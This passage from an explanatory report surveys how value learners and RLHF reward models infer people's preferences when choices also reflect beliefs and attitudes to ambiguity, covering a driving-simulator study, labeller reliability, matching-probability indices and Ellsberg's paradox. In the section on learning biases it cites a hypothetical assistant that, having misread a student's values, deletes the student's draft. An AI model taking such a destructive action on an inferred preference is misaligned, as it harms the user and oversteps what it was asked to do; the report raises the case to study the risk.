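If the costs are also unknown, the learner has the same problem as the economist with the voter, because the choices depend only on costs multiplied by probabilities. Singh and colleagues describe costs as a weighted sum of features, such as distance and speed, and assume that a person's weights are the same for every outcome. For each feature, the learner can then add up the products of weight and probability across all outcomes, and the total is the weight because the probabilities sum to 1. This would give the wrong answer if the weights changed with the outcome, for example if a driver minded falling behind more when the car in front braked.

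### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested the approach on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the other car carried on as before (30% chance), accelerated (30%), braked (30%) or changed lanes (10%). The drivers did not know these probabilities. They practised for one minute, then drove for a minute to provide training data and another to test the predictions.

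Planning several moves ahead made the step-by-step method unworkable. Singh and colleagues instead fixed the direction each side of the envelope faced, then fitted how far inward each side lay, along with the cost weights. They chose the values that made each driver's actions most probable under the Boltzmann formula, with ρ in place of average cost. For comparison, they fitted a model that used the true probabilities and average costs.

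The envelope model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten drivers, with improvements ranging from 2.6% to 22.0% and averaging about 11%. The largest improvement was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back, whose envelope put the chance of braking between roughly 50% and 85% when the true chance was 30%. The smallest was for a driver who followed at about three car lengths and had an envelope close to the true probabilities.

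For another cautious driver, including the envelope also changed the preferences the learner inferred. The table gives the weights on the four features that mattered most for following distance.

| What the driver tries to avoid | Average-cost model | Envelope model |
|---|---|---|
| Getting too close | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Falling behind | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Moving at a different speed | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Changing acceleration abruptly | 0.06 | 0.06 |

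The average-cost model could explain this driver's caution only as caring less about keeping up and more about being too close. The envelope model explained much of the caution as a response to uncertainty about what the other car would do, and it predicted distances 13% better. But for the driver who stayed six lengths back, none of these four weights changed by more than 0.05, so a better account of uncertainty doesn't always change the inferred values.

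Nobody knows the drivers' true weights, and better predictions don't prove that the envelope model found them. The drivers also had a minute's practice, during which they could have formed beliefs about how common braking was. A driver who behaved as if braking had at least a 50% chance may have disliked the ambiguity, or may have thought braking was more common than it was. Singh and colleagues attribute some of the model's worst predictions for this driver to slight overfitting, though these occurred when the cars were far apart and a mistake would have done little harm.

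### Why the worst case leaves out the experts

The fourth condition on ρ limits which attitudes the model can represent. Suppose a person thinks the probability of an event lies between l and u, and a bet pays x. In the worst case, a bet on the event wins with probability l and a bet against it wins with probability 1 − u. If utility is proportional to money, the two bets together are worth

lx + (1 − u)x = x − (u − l)x.

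Since u is at least l, this can never exceed x. Holding both bets guarantees x, so the model's values for a bet and its opposite add up to no more than the sure prize.

This suits an attitude that makes both bets less attractive. Heath and Tversky's students priced bets on unfamiliar facts at $5.96 on average for a $15 prize, which an envelope with u − l = 0.21 would explain. For familiar facts, the average was $7.12, which requires a width of only 0.05. But the median prices for the two bets on Stanford's campus housing were $7.50 and $10, which add up to $17.50, and no envelope allows a total above $15.

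The same limit applies with more possibilities. In the experiment with eight colours, the median student gave each single colour a decision weight of 0.19, in both the known box and the unknown one. These eight weights add up to 1.52, but an envelope allows a total of at most 1. The model therefore misses people's liking for unlikely gains as well as the premium they may place on a familiar subject. If the learner sees an expert bet on their own forecast but never against it, it can still fit the choices, but only by assuming the expert is more confident in the forecast than they are, so a liking for the subject looks like overconfidence.

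A weighted average of the best and worst cases would remove the limit, because a person who gives more weight to the best case can value the two bets at more than x. The weighted average would also violate the fourth condition, which Singh and colleagues' fitting method depends on.

Some other methods change the model of how people value the prizes. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, infer the point from which a person measures gains and losses, and how much more a loss matters than an equal gain. They demonstrate the method on a grid and on a model of ride-sharing passengers built from a company's prices and travel times. The method can capture loss aversion, but loss aversion, like risk aversion, affects how people value the prizes, and this can't explain Ellsberg's choices. Methods that learn only a utility function, the subject of *Learning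 Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), can't explain those choices either.

### Letting reliability vary between people

Another correction keeps the usual formula but allows some people to choose more reliably than others. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply it to RLHF. The chance that a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 0 becomes

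1 / (1 + exp(−σ(x)(r₁ − r₀))),

where x describes the labeller and σ(x) takes the place of β. All labellers share the same rewards r₁ and r₀. Those with a larger σ pick the better answer more often, so their labels count for more.

Doubling every σ and halving every reward would leave the choices unchanged, so Liu, Lu and Sun fix the size of one term in σ. They then alternate between small improvements to the rewards and to the reliability scores, holding one constant while they adjust the other. Their data came from 1,500 people, whose ratings gave 42,306 comparisons of answers. Labellers aged 55 to 64 and those somewhat familiar with language models had noticeably higher reliability scores than the groups they were compared with. Fluent English made only a slight difference.

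The higher scores may not mean better judgement. A labeller gets a high σ when their choices agree strongly with the shared rewards, so someone with unusual but firm preferences will look unreliable. Liu, Lu and Sun also found that picking the answer with the highest cautious estimate of reward usually scored better on a separate reward model than picking the one with the highest ordinary estimate. But both methods used the same learned rewards, so this comparison doesn't show that varying σ improved those rewards.

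The formula has a more basic problem with the competence effect. If money is all that counts, varying σ can't explain why Heath and Tversky's students bet on their own answers 22% of the time when they were unsure and 69% when they were confident. When σ is positive and answer 1 has the higher reward, the labeller picks it more than half the time. Making the labeller less reliable by lowering σ moves that figure towards 50% but never past it. When the two rewards are equal, changing σ has no effect, as was true of β.

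Liu, Lu and Sun allow σ to be zero or negative, to cover labellers who tend to prefer worse answers. But a negative σ leads to strange predictions. A β of about −14 fits the confident students' choices when the lottery was slightly better than their own answers. It also implies that if the lottery became slightly worse, they would bet on themselves only 30% of the time. The confident students evidently bet on their own answers because they liked doing so, not because they preferred worse odds.

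### Giving each source its own curve

Source functions can represent such a liking. A learner could put them into the Boltzmann formula by giving a bet that pays x if event E happens the value

V = wₛ(P(E)) × u(x),

and setting the chance of choosing it in proportion to exp(βV). Here wₛ is the person's curve for the source s that produces the event.

For seven winning colours out of eight, the median student's weights are 0.94 for the known box and 0.82 for the unknown one. With β = 10 and a prize worth 1, the student picks the unknown box 1/(1 + exp(10 × 0.12)) = 23% of the time. A learner with the ordinary formula would predict 50%, and to fit the 23% it would have to value the same prize at only 0.86 when it came from the unknown box. A learner with the source functions can fit the choices while keeping the prize's value the same for both boxes.

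A straight line is the easiest curve to fit. Using the two indices that Abdellaoui and colleagues calculated for each source, it has the form

wₛ(p) = 0.5 − pessimism/2 + (1 − insensitivity) × (p − 0.5)

for probabilities that are not too close to 0 or 1. The weights of an event and its opposite then add up to 1 − pessimism. A negative index takes the total above 1, which a risk envelope can't do. If utility is proportional to money, the median prices for the question about Stanford's campus housing imply a pessimism index of about −0.17. The prices for the similar question about the University of Nevada, which add up to $10, imply about 0.33. The formula can therefore represent a liking for one subject and a dislike of another in the same terms.

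Fitting it requires more than a record of choices. The learner would need:

- **The source of each option.** An experimenter can label two boxes, but outside the laboratory the learner has to decide whether football is one source or each league is a separate one.
- **The person's own probability for each event.** Without it, a low weight could reflect either doubt or dislike. The learner could ask for these probabilities separately or infer them from choices within a single source.
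- **Choices at several levels of probability from each source.** Bets with an even chance reveal dislike of a source but not insensitivity to it.
- **Choices between sure outcomes and bets with different prizes.** A sure outcome has a weight of 1, so it helps to separate the value of a prize from the weight of the event.

The learner must also assume that a prize is worth the same whichever source of uncertainty it depends on. This contradicts Heath and Tversky's explanation of the competence effect.

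Abdellaoui and colleagues estimated both utility and source functions from students' choices, but only for sums of money in a controlled experiment. None of the value learners described here estimates both for the other things people care about. The data used for RLHF are also poorly suited to this. Liu, Lu and Sun had each labeller's age, education and familiarity with language models, but their description of a labeller left out how well that person knew the subject of a question and how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. A labeller who trusts diet plans more than prescriptions would then look the same as one who trusts both equally but feels more competent about diet.

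### Learning the bias from data

All these corrections require someone to decide in advance which biases people have. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) show how a wrong assumption can mislead the learner. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. If the learner assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing at night. An assistant acting on that inference might even delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

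Shah and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn how people turn rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that this is impossible without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues made two. The first was that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. The second was either that the learner knows what the person wants in some tasks or that the person chooses almost optimally, and they tried both versions.

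They tested the idea on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around grids with rewards on seven squares. Six of the kinds also made Boltzmann-style random mistakes. In one version, the learner was given some of the rewards. It used 7,000 examples to learn how the person planned, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the other version, it was given none. It started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and its reward estimates together to fit the person's actions.

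The table shows how much of the maximum reward an assistant would get by following the inferred rewards. The overconfident person thinks each move is more likely to go as planned than it is.

| How the learner models the person | All 12 kinds | Optimal | Overconfident | Overconfident, with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 67% | 87% | 88% | 7% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 80% | 74% | 71% | 84% |
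| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 82% | 79% |
| Exact calculation that assumes optimal choice | 72% | 98% | 98% | 9% |

On average, learning how people plan worked better than either fixed assumption. But Shah and colleagues considered the results mixed, because replacing an exact calculation with a neural network reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it. The exact method reached 98% for an optimal person, compared with 87% for the network. This comparison favours the exact method because its assumption was correct for that person. The exact method's average over all 12 kinds of person was much lower because it failed badly with some who made random mistakes.

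Learning from known rewards did worse than the better of the two fixed assumptions for the overconfident person, whose bias concerns probabilities, with or without random mistakes. A method that is flexible enough to represent a distortion of probabilities won't necessarily learn it.

When the learner knew none of the rewards, it needed to start from the assumption that people choose nearly optimally. In one version, the network predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves on new grids without that assumption and 64% with it. But an assistant following the rewards inferred without the assumption would have obtained less than 3% of the maximum reward. A model can therefore predict people's choices better while inferring their values less accurately. This is a reason for caution about the driving study, which tested only prediction.

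Bets for cash could serve as the tasks with known rewards, if a dollar is worth the same to a person however they win it. But the assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks conflicts with the competence effect. To explain the choices of Heath and Tversky's confident students, a model has to add 0.80/β to the utility of betting on their own answers. For the unsure students, it has to subtract 1.27/β. A learner that discovered the confident students' bias and corrected for it everywhere would infer that the unsure students disliked betting on their own answers by 2.07/β, a larger error than the 1.27/β it would make with no correction.

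Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and suggest combining flexible learning with what researchers know about human biases. For attitudes to uncertainty, that would mean giving the learner data on the subject of each choice and how well the person thinks they know it, so that it could learn different biases for different subjects and levels of felt competence.

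## Measuring beliefs and uncertainty attitudes apart from values

A richer model of the chooser still has to infer people's beliefs, attitudes to uncertainty and values from the same choices. Another approach is to ask new questions, including some that don't involve the outcomes whose value to the person the learner is trying to infer. For example, a doctor could ask the patient with the painful knee to bet money on whether treatment B will work for somebody else. The patient's dislike of the scar shouldn't affect that bet.

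### Matching probabilities

A person's matching probability for an event is the known chance of winning a prize that they find exactly as attractive as winning the same prize if the event happens. The Ramsey–Savage method measures this probability, which can reflect both the person's belief about the event and their attitude to that source of uncertainty. Separating the two takes more than one bet.

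Experimenters usually find the matching probability with a list of choices. One option is the same on every line, such as €20 if a share index rises, while the other offers €20 with a chance that grows from line to line. The matching probability lies where the person switches to the second option.

The value of the prize cancels out of the comparison, and so does any tendency to distort known odds. If W is the decision weight of the event and w(p) is the weight of a known chance p, a person is indifferent when W × U(prize) = w(p) × U(prize), so the matching probability is the p for which W = w(p). Someone who treats every 50% chance as if it were 45%, whether or not the odds are known, still gives a matching probability of 50%. In *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016) built a method simple enough for a large survey, using a theorem which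 shows that matching probabilities can capture ambiguity attitudes. They found both ambiguity aversion and insensitivity to likelihood.

### Two indices from six bets

With Ellsberg's boxes, an experimenter can assume that people think each colour equally likely. Nobody can assume that about elections or treatments. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, introduced two indices that work even when the person's beliefs are unknown. They require three events that exclude one another and cover every possibility. The person gives a matching probability for each event and for each pair of events, which makes six bets. If mₛ is the average for the single events and m꜀ is the average for the pairs, the indices are

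aversion: b = 1 − m꜀ − mₛ

insensitivity: a = 3 × (1/3 − (m꜀ − mₛ)).

Suppose the average matching probabilities are 0.30 for single events and 0.55 for pairs. Then b = 1 − 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.15, and a = 3 × (0.333 − 0.25) = 0.25. The person treats the six bets as if their average chance of winning were 42.5%, which is 15% below the 50% average of their actual beliefs. When their belief in an event rises by 20 percentage points, the matching probability rises by only 15 points, a quarter less.

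The person's probabilities for the three single events add up to 1, so they average 1/3. Each event belongs to two of the three pairs, so the probabilities of the pairs add up to 2 and average 2/3. The average belief across all six bets must therefore be 50%, whatever the person believes about each event. As a result, someone who treats their own beliefs like known odds will score 0 on both indices.

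These bets could distinguish between the three patients described at the start of the report, who all prefer treatment A. The bets are on whether treatment B gives another patient a quick recovery, a slow recovery or no recovery. The table shows the matching probabilities each patient might give.

| The bet pays after | Patient who doubts B | Patient who dislikes unknown odds | Patient who minds the scar |
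|---|---|---|---|
| Quick recovery | 25% | 27.5% | 30% |
| Slow recovery | 25% | 27.5% | 30% |
| No recovery | 50% | 35% | 40% |
| Quick or slow recovery | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Quick or no recovery | 75% | 57.5% | 70% |
| Slow or no recovery | 75% | 57.5% | 70% |
| **Aversion, b** | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| **Insensitivity, a** | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The single bet on B working (fourth row) gives 50% for both of the first two patients, but they can be distinguished by the other five bets. The third patient bets as if B works 60% of the time and has no aversion to the odds, so they must have another reason for refusing B.

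The doctor can also work out what the second patient believes. If the matching probability rises in a straight line with the belief P, then

m = (a − b)/2 + (1 − a)P,

which is 0.05 + 0.75P for this patient. A matching probability of 0.50 implies a belief of 0.60. Two opposite bets, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's procedure, would not be enough for this calculation, because they don't reveal insensitivity.

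A value learner can mistake insensitivity for indifference to the outcome. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more than three events and works through an example in which the insensitivity index a is 0.43. To a person with that index, a safety measure that cuts the chance of an accident by 20 percentage points would feel like a cut of about 11. If they paid little for it, a learner that took the odds at face value would conclude that they didn't much mind having the accident.

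### Testing the indices under time pressure

In a working version of the paper, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment with 104 students in Rotterdam. The three events were that the Amsterdam share index would fall by more than 0.2% during the session, rise by more than 0.2%, or do neither. Some students had 25 seconds for each question in the first part, and none had a time limit in the second.

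Time pressure did not change aversion, but it raised insensitivity, which was 0.34 with a time limit and between 0.15 and 0.17 in every condition without one. Students scored similarly in the two parts, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.89, so the indices measured something fairly stable about each person.

If time pressure has the same effect on labellers, those who work quickly will respond too little to differences in how likely an answer is to be correct. A reward model trained on their labels would then underrate accuracy. Nobody has tested this with labellers, but a developer could do so by varying the time limit.

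### What the six bets can't remove

The indices are averages, and a person's attitude may differ between events that seem to belong together. In Ellsberg's box of 90 balls, suppose the 30 red balls are numbered 1 to 30 and the others 31 to 90. If an experimenter divides the draws into red, odd but not red, and even but not red, each event covers 30 balls, so the experimenter will find no ambiguity aversion. Dividing the draws into red, black and yellow may reveal a lot. *Belief hedges* proves that, under some technical conditions, every choice of events gives the same indices if and only if the relationship between beliefs and matching probabilities is a straight line. It also recommends avoiding events that the person thinks are less than 5% or more than 95% likely, because behaviour is irregular at those extremes.

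A more serious assumption for a value learner is that the prize is worth the same whichever bet wins it. The voter who needed money more if the mayor lost would score 0 on both indices, so the economist would not discover her own mistake from the scores.

Pride and embarrassment cause a different error. Suppose a person has no attitude to ambiguity, but losing a $15 bet on their own judgement embarrasses them as much as losing $3. A lottery with probability m of winning $15 matches the bet when 15m = 15P − 3(1 − P), so m = 1.2P − 0.2. The averages are 0.20 for single events and 0.60 for pairs, which give b = 0.20 and a = −0.20. The embarrassment would appear as ambiguity aversion in b. The negative value of a hints at the error, but a could easily be above zero for someone who was also insensitive to likelihood.

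Changing the prize can also help distinguish embarrassment from a source function, as it could for the students' bets on familiar and unfamiliar facts. If the prize is $150 and embarrassment stays the same, b falls to 0.02, whereas a source function would keep it at 0.20. But embarrassment may change with the prize, and in the smooth model, ambiguity aversion can also change with the stakes.

A doctor also can't assume that an index measured with cash applies to health, because Attema and colleagues' results for years of life differed from the usual pattern for money. The six bets would give the doctor a reasonable estimate of the patient's beliefs about B, but a less reliable estimate of how much the patient's dislike of unknown odds affects the choice of treatment.

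### Asking people what they expect

A quicker way to learn what someone believes is to ask them, as Manski recommended. If a student who leaves school early says a degree would double their income, low expectations about earnings probably don't explain the decision.

Experimenters can reward honest answers with a scoring rule, which sets the payment according to the stated probability r and what then happens. A common version pays 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − r² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is P expects to receive

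P(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − P)(1 − r²) = 1 − P + P² − (r − P)².

Only the last term depends on the answer, and it is smallest when r = P. But the incentive is weak near the truth. An answer that is off by 20 percentage points costs only four cents on average.

But a scored answer is itself a choice between bets, as Heath and Tversky pointed out. Saying 80% under this rule means accepting $0.96 if the event happens and $0.36 if it doesn't, and saying 60% means accepting $0.84 and $0.64. Anything that affects how people bet can therefore affect what they say:

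- Someone who believes 80% but whose utility is the square root of the money does best by saying about 74%.
- Someone who believes 80% but gives the event a decision weight of 0.58, and the remaining 0.42 to the lower payment, does best by saying 58%.
- The voter who needs money more if the mayor loses does best by saying 40% instead of 50%.

Rewarding people with chances to win one fixed prize, as Kőszegi and Rabin's procedure does, solves the problem for the risk-averse person if that person otherwise follows expected utility, but it doesn't help with the voter. An unscored question avoids turning the answer into a bet, but it gives people no reason to think carefully.

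An experimenter could ask an unscored question and compare the answer with the belief inferred from the six bets. If both were 60% for the second patient, the doctor could be more confident that this patient didn't secretly doubt B. Agreement wouldn't show that the belief was correct, so an assistant that uses the belief to interpret past choices should still use the best available odds for new ones.

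### Questions that distinguish values from attitudes

A learner can avoid some of these problems by comparing options that depend on the same event. Suppose someone chooses between five apples if it rains and five oranges if it rains. Their attitude to the weather affects the decision weight, but the same weight multiplies the value of both prizes, so the choice shows which fruit they prefer but not how strongly. If they believe rain has a 50% chance but give it a weight of 0.40, a Boltzmann learner that assumes 0.50 will underestimate the difference in value between the fruits by a fifth.

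For RLHF, the nearest equivalent is to compare answers on subjects the labeller knows equally well. Comparing two diet plans, for example, would largely remove the effect of any general preference for answers about diet. But developers couldn't learn from this comparison when a diet plan is better than a prescription, which may be what they need to know.

Another problem is telling whether a cautious person especially dislikes large losses or gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) let the learner design the choices the person faces. They describe the person by a number for how bad each outcome is and a rule that can give extra weight to the worst part of the distribution.

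Under one hypothesis about an investor, losing $100 is three times as bad as losing $50 (costs of 150 and 50), and the investor minimises average cost. Under another, the cost is the number of dollars lost, but the investor minimises the average of the mean loss and the mean loss in the worst half of outcomes.

| Choice | Large losses hurt more | Bad outcomes count more |
|---|---|---|
| Lose $50 for certain | **50** | **50** |
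| Even chance of losing $100 or nothing | 75 | 75 |
| | | |
| 70% chance of losing $100, otherwise nothing | 105 | **85** |
| Even chance of losing $100 or $50 | **100** | 87.5 |

The investor would choose the option with the lower figure in each pair, shown in bold. The first choice can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict the same answer. In the second choice, the worst half of outcomes is a $100 loss for both options, so an investor of the second kind compares only the mean losses, $70 and $75. An investor of the first kind also cares that one option makes a large loss more likely.

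Cheng and colleagues prove, under technical assumptions, that a question of this kind exists for any two different hypotheses on a finite list. If the true hypothesis is on the list, even random questions eventually identify it, though well-chosen questions did so much faster in their simulations. They extend the method to decisions over time, where the learner must also infer a discount rate. But the person always knows the odds, so the method separates values from attitudes to risk but not from attitudes to ambiguity.

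Newer methods choose questions in a similar way. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close the cup gets to people. The robot identifies which features the person taught poorly, discards what it inferred about those features, and asks the person to compare movements that differ in them. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In simulations, a robot that started from the corrected estimates performed 13.0% better after five questions than one using standard active learning.

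In a study with 12 people, both the corrected estimates and the explanations helped the robot recover the intended reward. The experimenters had told participants what the robot should achieve, so the experimenters could check the result against a known answer, which is rarely possible when people have their own goals. In the simulations, telling people to focus on one feature quickly taught the robot about that feature but not how to balance it against the others, and performance sometimes stalled or fell as the questions continued.

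A method that looks for the most informative question can also overlook the question that would expose its mistake. Suppose a learner considers only hypotheses in which people care about nothing but prizes and probabilities. If the learner believes the person gives red the same probability in both of Ellsberg's boxes, each hypothesis predicts a 50% chance that the person chooses the known box. The learner therefore expects no information from offering that choice and never offers it. Merker and colleagues' method shares this limitation because it uses the Bradley–Terry formula without any attitude to uncertainty. A designer has to include ambiguity aversion among the hypotheses or ask a few such questions regardless.

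### Past choices and written instructions

People could also tell an assistant in words how they want it to handle uncertainty. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares such instructions with learning from choices, using data from 267 adults in the United States. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between lotteries for them, with their earlier choices still visible. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

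The experimenters gave one agent only the person's first 13 choices and another only the written instructions. Both agents used Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. Their predictions could determine the person's bonus. The table shows how often different methods predicted the new choices.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
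| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| An expected-utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The gap between choices and instructions was small but statistically significant, and two well-chosen lottery questions were enough to match the instructions. Claude's descriptions did nearly as well as the choices themselves, so Ellis and Huang conclude that the main problem was that people struggled to put their preferences into words. The overall results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the instructions it wrote were no better than people's own.

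Results differed widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People were also poor judges of which worked better for them. When asked which agent should act for them, 56% picked the more accurate one, leaving out the ties, which is not significantly better than guessing.

Instructions were least accurate for people whose choices departed from expected utility. Someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Expected utility treats this as inconsistent, because the second pair of chances is the first pair divided by four. A participant could make up to four such departures in the experiment. Each one lowered the accuracy of the instructions by about 4.1 percentage points and the accuracy of the choices by 2.6.

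This result is weaker evidence about what people value than about how well the agents predict choices. The experiment scored both agents against what people chose next, so copying a person's mistake raised an agent's score. If someone wrote "go for the highest average payment" and then took a safer lottery, the experiment scored the instruction as wrong, whether they had described their preferences badly or failed to do what they intended.

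Written instructions could still serve as a check. The two Claude agents made different predictions for 25% of the new choices, and an assistant could ask a further question whenever that happened. It would need to ask because models given both kinds of information resolved such conflicts differently. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of its conflicts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own.

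Ellis and Huang's participants always knew the odds, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can describe their attitude to ambiguity. A patient might tell an assistant to go by the doctor's best estimate, yet keep choosing treatments with long records over equally promising new ones. The six bets could show whether the patient doubts the estimates or dislikes the missing information. If the patient dislikes the missing information, the assistant still has to decide whether to follow the instruction or the choices.

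## Which uncertainty attitudes count as part of what a person wants

Suppose the six bets show that a patient accepts the doctor's estimate for treatment B but dislikes not knowing the true odds. The best estimates of the chance of recovery are 65% for B and 60% for A. If the assistant picks A out of respect for this dislike, it can expect about five fewer recoveries for every 100 such patients, but if it picks B, it may push the patient into a gamble they had good reason to refuse. Even with a perfect model of the patient's choices, the assistant could not determine from that model alone which treatment to pick.

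Insensitivity to likelihood is the easiest attitude to treat as an error. If Wakker is right that it comes from the limits of perception and thinking, someone who reacts to a 20-point cut in risk as if it were 11 points has misjudged the cut. They don't necessarily care less about safety, and an assistant that can judge the cut correctly has no reason to copy their mistake. It is harder to say whether disliking unknown odds, or preferring to bet on familiar subjects, is an error.

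### Tossing a coin to pick the colour

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued that people have no good reason to avoid Ellsberg's unknown box, because they can give themselves even odds with it:

1. Toss a fair coin, and bet on red if it lands heads and on green if it lands tails.
2. If the ball turns out to be red, there was a 50% chance that the coin chose red.
3. If the ball turns out to be green, there was a 50% chance that the coin chose green.
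4. The chance of winning is therefore 50% whatever the box contains, the same as with the known box.

If the known box had only 49 winning balls out of 100, the coin would be the better choice whichever ball came out.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, replies that the guarantee holds only before the toss. Once the coin lands heads, the person has a bet on red from the unknown box, the kind of bet they wanted to avoid. They may then want to toss again or switch to the known box, so the plan works only if they can commit to the result. Ellsberg's original questions also did not allow for a coin toss, because each one fixed the colour in advance.

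Saito represents the disagreement by a number δ between 0 and 1, which measures how far a person believes that tossing a coin removes the ambiguity. Take the earlier maxmin example, in which the unknown box holds between 30% and 70% winning balls and the prize is $20. A bet on either colour is worth $6, and the known box is worth $10. If the person may choose the colour, the unknown box is worth

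δ × $10 + (1 − δ) × $6.

At δ = 1 the person values the two boxes equally, as Raiffa thought they should. At δ = 0 the coin doesn't raise the bet's value. If someone else chooses the colour, the bet is worth $6 whatever δ is.

Raiffa's defenders can answer that a person who accepts the plan before the toss and abandons it afterwards has changed their mind without learning anything about the box. This is a serious objection to avoiding the unknown box, but it doesn't apply to the patient. The coin works because a bet on red and a bet on green cancel each other's ambiguity, and a patient can't bet on treatment B failing. If B's true recovery rate is somewhere between 40% and 80%, tossing a coin between A and B gives a chance of recovery between 50% and 70%, which is still unknown.

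### Choices that survive reflection

Ellsberg was more interested in whether people stood by their choices than in whether they could avoid the ambiguity. They broke Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two options should not depend on cases where both pay the same. In the box of 90 balls, a bet on red and a bet on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Adding $100 for yellow to both bets should therefore not change which one people prefer, yet many switch from red to black. They switch because the extra $100 changes which bet has known odds.

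*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* reports that some people broke Savage's axioms cheerfully, while others did so sadly but persistently because they decided to follow their preferences over the axioms. Raiffa tended to break the axioms by intuition but felt guilty about it. Some people still wanted to keep their choices after thinking them over, including Savage himself, at least when Ellsberg last asked him. If even Savage wanted to break his own axioms, it is hard to say that everyone who does so is confused.

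But Ellsberg collected these reactions informally, and what people conclude on reflection may depend on which arguments they hear. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested this with 364 students, who each made one choice for a $10 prize. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. The students could bet on white, green or yellow. In some sessions they could also let a coin decide between green and yellow. Another student tossed the coin after drawing the balls, and the experimenters set the bet to match the toss, so nobody could back out.

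Before choosing, some students watched a video of Raiffa's argument, some watched a video explaining that the odds are still unknown after the coin lands, and some watched both. Neither video recommended a choice. When there was no coin option, an extra video suggested imagining one.

| Videos watched | Bet on white, no coin option | Bet on white, coin option | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
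| Raiffa's argument | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| The reply | Not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

After both videos, 58% of students bet on white if they had to pick a colour themselves, but only 23% did so if somebody else would toss the coin and hold them to the result. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, although Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it only after seeing the data. They conclude that many people who avoid ambiguity would, on reflection, like to be able to commit themselves to a random choice. The results support Ellsberg to some extent, since hearing both sides didn't make people without the coin give up their preference for known odds. They don't show that reflection strengthened that preference, because the rise from 45% to 58% could easily be due to chance.

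The result also suggests that an assistant could toss the coin and place the bet when opposite bets are available. This would give the person an even chance without leaving them to carry out the plan alone.

The videos changed choices without changing the prizes or the odds, so some students can't have fully understood the problem beforehand. Of those without the coin option, 17% said the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 3% of those with it. Kuzmics and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck on choices with known odds, in which people saw that one of their choices broke a rule they had endorsed. In 47% of cases they changed the choice, and in 13% they gave up the rule. If a person keeps a choice after reflection, that is therefore good evidence that it reflects what they want, but a learner can't assume without asking that they would keep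 it.

Some avoidance of ambiguity is hard to defend on any view. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian and Lazarus (2023) offered 708 Americans a gamble that pays $3 if two balls drawn from the same box match in colour, with the first ball put back before the second draw. The known box holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, which gives a 50% chance of a match. The unknown box holds red and blue balls in an undisclosed mixture. Any uneven mixture gives a higher chance, for example 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% with 60 of one colour and 40 of the other, so the unknown box is never worse. Yet around half of the participants preferred the known box (55% in the paper's abstract, 45% in its introduction), and on average they would pay 8.5% more for it.

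Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people dislike ambiguity itself and not just the bad results it might bring. They argue that misunderstanding can't be the main cause, because participants who compared two boxes with partly unknown contents preferred the one with the more uneven mixture. But participants may also have disliked complicated gambles, since they valued the two-ball gamble on the known box below a one-ball bet on it, even though both win exactly half the time. An assistant that copied their choices would pay more for the known box, even though it can't win more often than the ambiguous one.

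### Acting without exact probabilities

Other defenders of Ellsberg's choosers say that the axioms are too strict. Someone who knows only that a box holds between 0 and 60 black balls has no basis for a single probability, so it may be more honest to use the whole range. Arlo-Costa and Helzner consider Ellsberg's pattern perfectly rational, and describe two ways of revising the theory to allow it. Ellsberg gave up the sure-thing principle, while the philosopher Isaac Levi kept it and gave up the assumption that a person can rank every pair of options.

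On Levi's view, an option is acceptable if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of the probabilities the person considers possible. In the box of 90 balls, red is best if there are fewer than 30 black balls, and black is best if there are more, so both bets are acceptable. The person may then use a further rule to decide between them, such as choosing the bet with the better worst case. With that rule, they bet on red in the first pair and on black or yellow in the second, which is Ellsberg's pattern. Because their beliefs and values don't determine which bet to take, choosing red doesn't mean they think red more likely or value the prize more when red wins it.

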